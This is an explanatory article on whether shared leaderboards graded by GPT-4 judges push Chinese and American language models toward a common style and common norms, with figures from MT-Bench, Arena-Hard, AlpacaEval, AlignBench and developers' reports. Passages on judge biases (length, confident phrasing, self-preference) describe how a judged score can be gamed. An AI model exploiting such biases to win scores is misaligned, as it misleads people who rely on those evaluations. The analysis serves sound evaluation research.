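# Shared leaderboards and AI judges as a possible source of common style and values in Chinese and American language models

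## The benchmarks, the judges and the claim

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers compare these models on benchmarks (shared sets of test questions) and publish the results on leaderboards (public rankings by score). Since 2023, Chinese and American developers have reported results on many of the same benchmarks. Some of these have a correct answer to every question, while others consist of open requests, such as drafting a travel post or designing software, for which nobody could write an answer key. For several of the open-request benchmarks, the organisers use another language model to grade the answers, usually one from the GPT-4 family made by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT.

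If a company in Beijing and a company in California both work to raise a score that GPT-4 assigns, their models may come to write in the style GPT-4 scores highly. They might also come to express the same moral and political norms, which is called value homogenization. How plausible this is depends largely on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | Who scores the answers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
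| MMLU | 15,908 multiple-choice questions | An answer key | Percentage correct |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | GPT-4 | Mean grade from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | About 800 requests | A GPT-4 model | Win rate against a baseline model |
| Arena-Hard | 500 requests | A GPT-4 model | Win rate against a baseline model |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors type | The visitors | Rating on a chess-like scale |

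MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a model judge, a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two (researchers also write "LLM-as-a-judge"). These three are judged benchmarks, while MMLU is an answer-key benchmark. Chatbot Arena is neither, because people judge the answers.

### How the five tests work

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for American graduate and medical licensing exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing yields 25%. The tester gives the model a question and counts as its answer whichever letter, A, B, C or D, the model assigns the highest probability. The largest GPT-3 model reached 43.9% in 2020, and Hendrycks and colleagues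 estimated expert-level accuracy at roughly 90%. Length, layout and courtesy cannot affect the score, because the model contributes only a letter and no judge assesses its writing. The answer key can still reflect norms, since the philosophy questions include everyday moral scenarios whose correct answers follow widespread moral intuitions, but the key is the same for every model.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had observed that users strongly prefer a trained assistant to the raw model underneath it, but that MMLU often fails to tell the two apart. They wrote ten questions by hand in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, natural science and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. In one, the model writes a blog post about a trip to Hawaii,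 then has to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. A script sends each answer to GPT-4 with instructions to act as an impartial judge and consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". GPT-4 writes a short explanation and then a grade from 1 to 10. A model's score is its mean grade over all 160 turns. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, a raw model from Meta, scored 2.61.

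AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use comparisons instead of grades. In both, the judge chooses between a model's answer and one from a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval's later version also corrects for answer length.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard with almost no human labour. They started with 200,000 requests from Chatbot Arena users, removed duplicates, longer conversations and everything not in English, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, then rated each request on seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and technical accuracy. They discarded requests with low ratings and kept 500, two from each of 250 topics. To test a model, they pair each of its answers with one from GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4-Turbo writes its own solution, then compares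 the two answers on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, so a full test takes 1,000 judgments and costs about 20 dollars. OpenAI models therefore helped choose the questions, wrote the baseline answers and judged the comparisons. Li and colleagues checked the choice of questions against the majority view of three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found 85.6% agreement on a sample of 200.

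Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. LMSYS, a research group centred at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in spring 2023. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published the first ranking in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), after a week and 4,700 votes. It already included a Chinese model, ChatGLM-6B from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which ranked fifth of nine. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, according to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%. The total had passed 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The platform has since changed its name to LMArena and then, in January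 2026, to Arena.

### From verdicts to scores

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats the baseline's. With ties as half a win, the formula is

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

A model that wins 270 of 500 comparisons and ties 40 has a win rate of (270 + 20) / 500, or 58%. Parity with the baseline is 50%. Arena-Hard also weights a clear loss more heavily than a narrow one.

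Chatbot Arena cannot use a win rate against one baseline, because its visitors see pairs drawn from dozens of models. It needs a scale on which models that never met can still be compared, and LMSYS borrowed one from chess. In the Elo system each player has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 / 1.56 gives A a 64% chance of winning. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. In the December 2023 ranking, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 1217 and Yi-34B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI, had 1102. The formula predicts that voters with a preference would choose GPT-4-Turbo about 66% of the time. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would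 not change them.

Chess federations update the ratings after each game, so that recent games count for more. That makes sense for players who improve. A released model mostly stays as it is, and LMSYS had the complete record of votes in any case. LMSYS, in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), therefore announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which looks for the one set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes together as probable as possible. In its usual form each model m has a coefficient ξ_m, and

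P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m))

This is the curve used for chess ratings, with a different base. The platform multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls this step "purely cosmetic". The average ratings hardly changed after the switch, but the margins of error became more reliable.

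The same arithmetic converts a 58% win rate on a judged benchmark into a lead of about 56 points. The two numbers look interchangeable, and developers can easily present them side by side, but leaderboard points are based on a crowd's choices and the win rate on a single model's.

### The case for letting a model judge

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so researchers wanted a substitute. Zheng and colleagues used two settings to test whether GPT-4 was a good one.

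For MT-Bench, the researchers had six models answer all 80 questions and recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they treated as experts. Each expert compared pairs of anonymous answers to at least 20 questions, following instructions similar to GPT-4's. This produced about 3,000 votes. For Chatbot Arena, the researchers drew 3,000 votes at random from its early records. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, judged the same pairs. A verdict counted as a win only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. This precaution was necessary because, given two nearly identical answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap in only 65% of cases, and Claude in 24%.

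The researchers defined agreement as the chance that two judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the first turn of MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 85% of cases and the experts agreed with one another in 81%, compared with 50% expected by chance. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% by chance. GPT-4 agreed with Arena voters in 87% of cases without ties and 64% with them. The paper's main claim, that agreement is over 80% and at the same level as agreement between humans, refers to the comparisons without ties.

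GPT-4 seems to agree with people more often than people agree with each other, and Zheng and colleagues give a mundane explanation in an appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge who picks A agrees with two of the three. Anyone who reliably sides with the majority will therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other. GPT-4 matched the majority verdict 85% of the time and individual experts matched it 90% of the time, though the experts had some advantage because their own votes helped to form the majority.

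Agreement also varied widely around the average. The six models ranged from raw LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and many of the pairs were unevenly matched. GPT-4 and the experts nearly always agreed when one model was far better, but agreement fell to about 70% when the two were close. The lower figure is probably more relevant to developers at the top of a leaderboard, who mostly compete with near equals. Chiang and colleagues later got slightly less favorable results when they had two graduate students serve as experts and verify the facts in each answer with a search engine, taking three to five minutes per comparison. GPT-4 agreed with these experts in 76% to 81% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%.

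GPT-4 is still a good judge for sorting strong models from weak ones. Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models, two of them Chinese, had a rank correlation of 93% with the ranking by Arena's voters. But this kind of agreement doesn't measure the judge's taste. Suppose a judge disagrees with the human majority in 15 of 100 comparisons. The agreement rate is 85% whether those 15 disagreements follow no pattern or all favor the answer with more headings. A developer who tunes a model to this judge can gain from the disagreements only in the second case, by learning to add headings. The difference is even harder to see in rankings, because strong models tend to be both more accurate and more polished, so a judge who rewarded only polish might put them in nearly the right order.

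The evidence that AI judges share a taste is suggestive but mixed. On the Arena votes, excluding ties, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with one another in 94% to 96% of pairwise comparisons and with people in 83% to 87%. The models may share a preference that people hold less firmly, or equally, individual visitors may vote carelessly, which would lower anyone's agreement with them. When ties are included, GPT-4 agrees with human voters (64%) almost as often as with the other two models (66%). Li and colleagues found a larger spread when they ran Arena-Hard with different judges. The ranking from Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro had a 95% correlation with that of Arena's voters, compared with 77% for Claude-3-Opus and 71% for Meta's Llama-3-70B. Either these judges reward different qualities in an answer or some are less reliable. In both cases, it matters which judge developers have in common.

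### The claim in four links

The suspicion that shared leaderboards make Chinese and American models alike is a chain of four statements:

1. Developers in both countries aim at the same judged scores.
2. The judge has preferences that go beyond correctness.
3. Aiming at the score changes the model that a developer releases.
4. The change reaches norms as well as style.

All four have to hold for the full conclusion, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

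Developers can report results on the same benchmark without training toward the same target. A company may run MT-Bench once, after training has finished, and publish the score because readers expect it. In that case the judge has had no influence on the model. The claim of a shared target also fails if the scores developers are actually trying to raise come from benchmarks graded with an answer key rather than by a judge.

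The judge's instruction lists creativity and level of detail alongside accuracy, so it has preferences beyond correctness almost by design. It is still unclear how strong these preferences are and how far they differ from those of human readers. Some also suspect that judges favour answers from related models.

A score can change a model only by acting on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example conversations and then reward it for answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate highly. Zheng and colleagues trained the small LLaMA-7B model on about 3,000 conversations, chosen because they contained several replies by GPT-4. The model's MT-Bench grade rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Training on the full collection, about 75 times as much text, brought MMLU to 47.1%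 but the MT-Bench grade only to 6.00. The researchers wrote that the small set had taught the model "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)". A judged score can therefore rise quickly with hardly any gain in knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that the score changed the model, because the researchers trained it directly on GPT-4's conversations and used GPT-4's grades only afterwards.

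The step from style to norms is the largest. Style here means the features of an answer other than its content, such as length, lists, headings and tone. A normative preference is a tendency to favour answers that express certain moral, political or refusal norms. Refusal norms concern which requests a model should decline. Two answers about a strike differ in style if they give the same account but only one uses bullet points, and in norms if one sides with the strikers or declines to discuss the matter. Style and norms can overlap. An answer that opens by noting that reasonable people disagree has a certain tone, but it also takes a position on how a model should treat politics.

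The judged benchmarks contain few prompts that could bring about this last step. None of MT-Bench's eight categories is for moral or political questions, and Zheng and colleagues concede that their study "largely neglects safety". Arena-Hard's filter favours technical problems, so game development and mathematical proofs rank high among its topics. Two answers to such requests seldom differ in their norms, so the judge can seldom reward one norm over another. Norms would then have to spread indirectly, for instance because a developer who imitates GPT-4's way of writing also imitates its opinions. But a developer could do that without a leaderboard, so it is hard to identify the scores as the cause.

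## Which rankings Chinese and American developers reported

This explanation would first require developers in China and the United States to aim at the same judged scores. Their aims are hard to observe, but companies usually publish a technical report with an important model, and they include scores they want readers to compare. The table lists results on open-ended requests that three Chinese companies reported in 2023 and 2024: Alibaba (which develops the Qwen models), 01.AI and DeepSeek. Percentages are win rates. Scores on MT-Bench and the Chinese-language AlignBench are grades from 1 to 10.

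| Model | Developer | Date | Test | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B-Chat | Alibaba | 2023 | 300 instructions in Chinese | Three annotators | Behind GPT-4 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 01.AI | December 2023 | AlpacaEval | A model judge | 94.08% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 01.AI | December 2023 | Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 1110 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 01.AI | December 2023 | SuperCLUE | Not named by 01.AI | 71.87 |
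| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | DeepSeek | June 2024 | Arena-Hard | A GPT-4 model | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | DeepSeek | June 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | A GPT-4 model | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | DeepSeek | June 2024 | MT-Bench | A GPT-4 model | 8.77 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | DeepSeek | June 2024 | AlignBench | A GPT-4 model | 7.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Alibaba | Late 2024 | Arena-Hard | A GPT-4 model | 81.2% |
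| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Alibaba | Late 2024 | MT-Bench | A GPT-4 model | 9.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | Arena-Hard | GPT-4-Turbo-1106 | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4-Turbo-1106 | 70.0% |

### From annotators to GPT-4

For its first Qwen chat models, Alibaba collected 300 instructions in Chinese, on subjects from general knowledge to creative writing and coding, and asked three human annotators to rank the answers by helpfulness, informativeness and validity. The annotators also ranked answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but neither model was used as a judge. Alibaba reported scores on MMLU and several other answer-key benchmarks too, but doubted that such tests could measure how useful a chat model is. By Qwen2.5, it wanted an evaluation that needed as little human work as possible, and it used MT-Bench and Arena-Hard for open-ended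 requests.

In *Yi* (2024), 01.AI published only results from outside the company. It had gathered questions from AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and another public set, and had written its own about helpfulness and harmlessness. It withheld the results, saying that the criteria and prompt wording strongly influence such scores and that its own choices might be unfair to other models. Instead it reported Yi-34B-Chat's standing on three public rankings as of 21 December 2023. Published scores are therefore an incomplete guide to the tests a developer looks at, since 01.AI's table of results does not show that it also had questions from MT-Bench.

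The company listed the AlpacaEval score under "Human Evaluations", beside the Chatbot Arena rating. It explained that AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, but didn't mention that another model picks the better answer. The two rankings differ. On AlpacaEval, Yi-34B-Chat (94.08%) and Meta's Llama 2 70B (92.66%) both scored higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo (89.37%). Arena's voters ranked GPT-3.5-Turbo first of the three, with 1117 points to Yi's 1110 and Llama's 1077. Under the rating formula, voters with a preference would choose GPT-3.5-Turbo over Yi about 51% of the time and over Llama about 56% of the time. These differences are small, and the two rankings used different questions and opponents, so the results don't prove that the model judge's preferences were unusual.

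Alibaba also blurred the line between human and model verdicts by presenting MT-Bench and Arena-Hard as measures of how well Qwen2.5 matches human preferences. DeepSeek was more explicit. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it stated that language models had judged the open-ended tests, named GPT-4-Turbo-1106, and said it had kept the benchmarks' original settings. (The report's text gives DeepSeek-V3's Arena-Hard score as "over 86%", but its table gives 85.5.) The label matters a little because a team that thinks of a score as human preference has less reason to ask whose preferences it is optimizing for.

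It is also doubtful how far the judged benchmarks amount to one target. DeepSeek built its coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, on the general model DeepSeek-V2, and reported both on the same four judged tests:

| Test | DeepSeek-V2 Chat | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 38.9% | 36.9% |
| MT-Bench | 8.97 | 8.77 |
| AlignBench | 7.91 | 7.84 |

All four tests use a GPT-4 judge. If the scores mostly measured how well a model suited GPT-4's taste in writing, they would probably rise and fall together, but one rose by 23 points while the other three fell slightly. It is more likely that the coding model did better on Arena-Hard's many programming questions. Alibaba's figures support the same conclusion. Its older Qwen2-72B narrowly beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on MT-Bench, 9.12 to 9.08, but lost to it on Arena-Hard, 48.1% to 69.3%. MT-Bench scores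 were already near the top of the scale by then, so small differences on it would mean little.

### American models in the same tables

DeepSeek printed its two judged scores for DeepSeek-V3 beside those of five other models, three of them American:

| Model | Developer | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 85.5% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 85.2% | 52.0% |
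| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Alibaba | 81.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 80.4% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | DeepSeek | 76.2% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 69.3% | 40.5% |

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba both included American models in their tables. DeepSeek tested closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude through their developers' paid APIs. Alibaba listed Arena-Hard scores for Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The two companies give identical Arena-Hard figures for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B, which suggests that at least one of them copied existing numbers instead of running the test again.

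The tables therefore show that Chinese developers compared their models with American ones, on tests that American researchers had designed and with an OpenAI model as judge. They are weak evidence of what American developers were aiming for. DeepSeek decided to test GPT-4o on Arena-Hard without OpenAI's involvement, so GPT-4o's score there does not show that OpenAI paid any attention to the test.

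Some convergence could happen even if only Chinese developers paid attention to the rankings. OpenAI trains both the judge and some of the models it scores, so GPT-4o may already resemble what GPT-4-Turbo scores highly. A Chinese developer who tuned a model to that judge would move it towards OpenAI's style, even if OpenAI changed nothing. This version of the first link requires weaker assumptions than the original, but it makes a different prediction. Chinese models should come to resemble OpenAI's in particular, with no reason to expect the same of Anthropic's or Meta's.

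DeepSeek-V3's lead on AlpacaEval is the most suspicious result in the table. It beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 18 points on that benchmark but by only 0.3 on Arena-Hard. On tests with fixed answers, neither model leads consistently. DeepSeek-V3 is level on MMLU (88.5% to 88.3%) and well ahead on a set of competition mathematics problems (90.2% to 78.3%), but behind on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (59.1% to 65.0%), and on repairing real software (42.0% to 50.8%). DeepSeek interpreted the AlpacaEval result as a sign of skill at writing and at simple questions, which may be right. The benchmark corrects for length, so longer answers alone probably don't explain the gap. But a better fit to GPT-4-Turbo's other preferences could also explain it, and the table doesn't show which explanation is correct.

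Developers also compare Chinese and American models on tests of judging ability. RewardBench, released in 2024, presents pairs of answers and checks whether a model picks the one the compilers marked as better. DeepSeek reported an average of 87.0% for DeepSeek-V3, against 84.6% to 86.7% for three versions of GPT-4o and 84.2% and 88.7% for two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taking the majority of six votes raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 89.6%.

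Alibaba used the same test for its reward model, the model that scores answers during training, and got 91.6%, compared with 92.0% and 94.1% for two reward models from the American chip company Nvidia. It then tested all three on its own collection of Chinese human preferences. Its own model scored 61.3%, and Nvidia's scored 50.5% and 60.0%. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the Nvidia model that scored 92.0% on the shared test predicted the Chinese annotators' choices barely better than chance. Even the best model did not score very high, which may mean that the annotators' choices were noisy. Alibaba also had an obvious interest in a test on which its own model came first. Still, a high score on the shared test did not guarantee that a model would match Chinese readers' preferences.

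### A Chinese test with an American judge

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) built *AlignBench* to test Chinese models in Chinese, as a counterpart to the English-language MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, but they still used an American model as the judge. Most of them worked at Tsinghua University or at Zhipu AI, the Beijing company that runs the ChatGLM chat service. The benchmark's 683 questions came mainly from users of that service, and researchers added some difficult ones. The largest of its eight categories are professional knowledge (124 questions), role play (116) and mathematics (112). Another 58 questions test knowledge of Chinese language, culture and history.

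OpenAI's models had a hand in nearly every step:

1. GPT-4 drafted a reference answer to each question, because annotators found the questions too hard to answer from scratch. The annotators then checked and revised the drafts.
2. GPT-3.5 and two Chinese models answered the candidate questions, and GPT-4 graded their answers. Liu and colleagues threw out the half with the highest average grades as too easy.
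3. To test a model, they give GPT-4 the question, the model's answer and the reference answer. GPT-4 grades the answer on several criteria and then gives it an overall grade from 1 to 10, under a rule that the reference answer is worth an 8.

The reference answers pull the scores towards GPT-4's way of answering, to a degree that depends on how thoroughly the annotators rewrote the drafts. The criteria vary with the type of question. For mathematics they are correctness, user satisfaction, logical coherence and completeness. For writing, creativity and richness replace completeness. For the 38 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, they include "fairness and responsibility". That criterion is openly normative, and an American model applies it to Chinese answers. It probably has very little effect on a model's total score, because it applies to only about 6% of the test and is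 one of four criteria for those questions.

Liu and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4, against Chinese-speaking annotators on 400 of the questions. Eight models answered each question, and the annotators graded all 3,200 answers. GPT-4's average grades for the eight models had a correlation of 0.998 with the annotators' averages. For single pairs of answers that the annotators had graded differently, GPT-4 picked the same winner 75% of the time. Agreement was highest for Chinese language and culture (82%) and professional knowledge (80%). It was 70% for writing and basic language tasks, and lowest for open-ended questions (68%).

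If the judge had its own taste, we would expect roughly this pattern, because taste matters most where there is no single correct answer. But people also disagree with one another more about such questions, and the low figure for basic tasks, which include classifying texts and extracting information, doesn't fit this explanation at all. As with MT-Bench, the near-perfect correlation for whole models is little evidence about taste, because the eight models ranged from GPT-4 to small open ones.

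GPT-4 was expensive for Chinese developers, so Liu and colleagues also offered a substitute called CritiqueLLM, which they said recovered 95% of GPT-4's ability as an evaluator. They had both judges grade the same 17 models. These are the eight with the highest grades from GPT-4:

| Model | Developer | Grade from GPT-4 | Grade from CritiqueLLM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | OpenAI | 8.01 | 7.58 | −0.43 |
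| GPT-4-0613 | OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.83 | −0.70 |
| ChatGLM-Turbo | Zhipu AI | 6.24 | 6.36 | +0.12 |
| ERNIE Bot 3.5 | Baidu | 6.14 | 5.91 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | OpenAI | 6.08 | 5.68 | −0.40 |
| ChatGLM-Pro | Zhipu AI | 5.83 | 5.73 | −0.10 |
| Spark 2 | iFlytek | 5.74 | 5.51 | −0.23 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | Alibaba | 5.72 | 5.41 | −0.31 |

GPT-4-0613 lost more points than any other model when CritiqueLLM replaced it as judge. The three OpenAI models lost 0.51 points on average, the four ChatGLM models gained 0.04, and the other ten lost 0.16. Liu and colleagues warned with both sets of grades that the judge tends to favour itself. If CritiqueLLM were merely stricter with very good answers, OpenAI's models would also have lost the most, since they were at the top, but this wouldn't explain why ChatGLM-Turbo, in third place, gained.

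The order hardly changes, except that GPT-3.5-Turbo falls behind ChatGLM-Pro. The change is larger in the half of the test that leaves out mathematics and logic. GPT-4 scored itself slightly above ChatGLM-Turbo, 7.59 to 7.49, whereas CritiqueLLM scored ChatGLM-Turbo above GPT-4, 7.73 to 7.26. On these language questions, each judge gave the higher score to the model from its own country. These are single runs by a team with a stake in ChatGLM, so a gap of a few tenths is weak evidence.

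An AI judge built in Beijing need not have distinctively Chinese preferences, either. According to *CritiqueLLM* (2023), most earlier judge models learned from evaluations written by GPT-4, and their critiques were too vague to tell answers apart. To produce better training data, a model first grades answers with the help of stand-in reference answers. Further prompting then adapts these critiques to other settings, such as comparing two answers without a reference. The resulting judge's average grades for whole models followed human grades as well as GPT-4's did. If GPT-4 wrote the critiques in the first step, the new judge would have inherited some of its preferences. Liu and colleagues also measure success by the share of GPT-4's ability that CritiqueLLM recovers, which rewards closeness to GPT-4.

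### Reporting a score and aiming at it

01.AI denies in *Yi* that it trained its chat model to raise benchmark scores, writing, "We do not engage in targeted optimization of our chat model." It cited Goodhart's principle, that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target, and said it used benchmarks only to make sure that chat training had not damaged the underlying model's knowledge. It also gave the model the 2023 Hungarian high school final exam in mathematics, to see whether it had merely become good at the usual mathematics benchmarks. The larger Yi model did well on both the exam and those benchmarks.

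The denial appears in a passage about benchmarks with answer keys, and it is unclear whether it also covers AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. 01.AI advertised its results on those two in the paper's abstract. It also had some interest in preference scores during development. To show that its training examples were good, it compared how quickly preference for the model rose as it added more of them with how quickly it rose as it added conversations from a public collection.

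01.AI's account of those examples suggests another way for models to end up alike. There were fewer than 10,000, and its engineers wrote and polished them by hand. They adapted the default format for answers from LIMA, an earlier English-language project. It had an introduction, a body that was usually a bulleted list, and a conclusion. They chose the mixture of subjects by trying different proportions and comparing the results in their own human evaluations. If a GPT-4 judge gives bulleted lists higher scores, borrowing this format could have given Yi both a familiar style and a higher score, even if nobody at 01.AI had consulted the judge.

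DeepSeek made no such denial. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* ends with plans for future research, including broader evaluation methods to prevent a "tendency towards optimizing a fixed set of benchmarks", which could give a misleading impression of what models can do. DeepSeek was warning about the field, or perhaps about itself, not admitting that it had tuned DeepSeek-V3 to Arena-Hard. But it clearly considered benchmarks when training the model. It said it used requests from coding, mathematics, writing and role play in the final stage because the variety brings the model closer to human preferences and improves benchmark results. Alibaba found that a higher score on tests for reward models did not reliably lead to a better chat model, and that optimizing too hard for one such test could worsen results on others.

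Scores from successive models offer a rough check on these statements. If a developer had tuned a model specifically to the judge, the judged scores should have risen much faster than the others. That did not happen between DeepSeek-V2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The judged scores rose by 19.5 points on AlpacaEval and 9.3 on Arena-Hard, while GPQA rose by 17.8, the set of competition mathematics problems by 15.5 and an American mathematics contest by 22.5.

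Between Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba's Arena-Hard score rose by 33 points, compared with 14 for mathematics problems and 7 for a harder version of MMLU. But the score on a test of new programming problems rose by 23, and DeepSeek's coding model showed that Arena-Hard responds strongly to programming ability, so better programming may explain part of the gain. Points on different tests are also not equivalent, so this kind of comparison could reveal only very crude tuning to the judge. It would not detect a developer who improved a model in general and adjusted its manner a little to suit the judge.

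### The growing weight of checkable answers

Judged benchmarks can matter as targets only to the extent that developers give them attention. 01.AI put AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena in the summary of its paper. About nine months later, DeepSeek opened its DeepSeek-V3 report with an outline of the main results that covered knowledge, coding, mathematics and reasoning but included no judged scores. All 22 rows of the chat model's main table are scored by checking for a fixed answer, compliance with a formal rule or a working program. The judged benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 follow in a small separate table. Two of the 13 tests in Alibaba's main table for Qwen2.5 are judged. The companies differ in other ways, so comparing 01.AI with DeepSeek does not isolate change over time.

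DeepSeek reported four scores from AI judges for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in June 2024, but only two for DeepSeek-V3 that December, leaving out MT-Bench and AlignBench. Without AlignBench, which is in Chinese, the remaining judged tests were both in English. For Chinese, DeepSeek reported C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam like MMLU, a test of short factual questions, and a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The published scores for DeepSeek-V3 therefore include GPT-4's assessment of its English prose but not its Chinese.

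Style counts for little in the tests that took up more of the space, as it does in MMLU. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a real complaint about a piece of software and has to fix the code. For Codeforces, a competitive programming site, the score is the percentage of human contestants the model would beat. DeepSeek also reported scores on two mathematics competitions, one American (39.2%) and one Chinese (43.2%), where the final answer is marked right or wrong. Competing on such tasks may well give Chinese and American models similar abilities without pushing them towards a common style.

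Developers cannot use checkable tasks to teach a model how to write a letter or give advice, so they need another training signal. DeepSeek used a reward model trained from DeepSeek-V3, along with DeepSeek-V3's votes on its own answers. By DeepSeek's account, GPT-4-Turbo graded the finished model but did not supply the rewards used to train it.

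## What model judges reward in style

A model judge receives its instructions, the user's request and one or two answers, but not the names of the models that wrote them. For mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues recommended also giving it a reference solution, because a wrong answer could mislead GPT-4 even on problems it solved correctly when asked separately. In 20 judgments on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times without a reference solution and 3 times with one.

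Judges' instructions vary between benchmarks. MT-Bench's mention level of detail, while Arena-Hard's call for answers that are "clear and not verbose or excessive". *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reprints the Arena-Hard instructions in full. The judge first writes its own answer, then looks for mistakes in the two answers it is comparing. It then considers whether they are helpful, relevant and concise, whether they are creative "when needed", and whether they leave out anything important. The instructions don't specify how to weigh missing details against wordiness, and they don't mention headings or lists.

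If one answer is plainly wrong, this vagueness does little harm. If both are about equally good, the judge has to decide on some other basis, and taste comes in. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, write the verdict as a function of three things:

verdict = f(Q, Z, C)

Q is how well each answer does the task, Z is the set of features irrelevant to the task, such as tone and layout, and C is the context in which the judge sees the answers. A judge is biased if changing Z or C systematically changes the verdict while Q stays the same. It makes an ordinary error if it misjudges Q. For example, a judge that accepts the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 because it can't compare decimals is making an error, but one that accepts the claim only when the sentence starts with "Undoubtedly" is biased. A developer can exploit that bias by training a model to sound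 sure of itself.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the new version before the old one. A list of five items thus became a list of ten, with every point repeated. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 was good at spotting outright repetition, but length still affects the judgments of GPT-4 models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports a tournament in which models argued in 100, 200 or 300 words and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. The debaters' ratings rose with the number of words. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how length affected leaderboard scores by asking the same models for longer and shorter answers. GPT-4-Turbo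 is both the judge and the baseline on AlpacaEval, so its ordinary answers score 50% by definition. It scored 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be concise but still give all the necessary information. Claude 2.1 ranged from 9.2% to 24.4%.

People like longer answers too. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) analyzed MT-Bench's published verdicts and found a strong correlation between length and win rate for both human annotators and GPT-4. Some of this is surely reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more. AlpacaEval's creators at first didn't adjust for length because people in their data showed a similar bias. They changed their minds after developers began to compete on the leaderboard and it became clear that models could gain from length in ways that human readers probably wouldn't have rewarded.

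### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They used the judge's verdicts on more than 120 models to estimate the effect of length in two steps.

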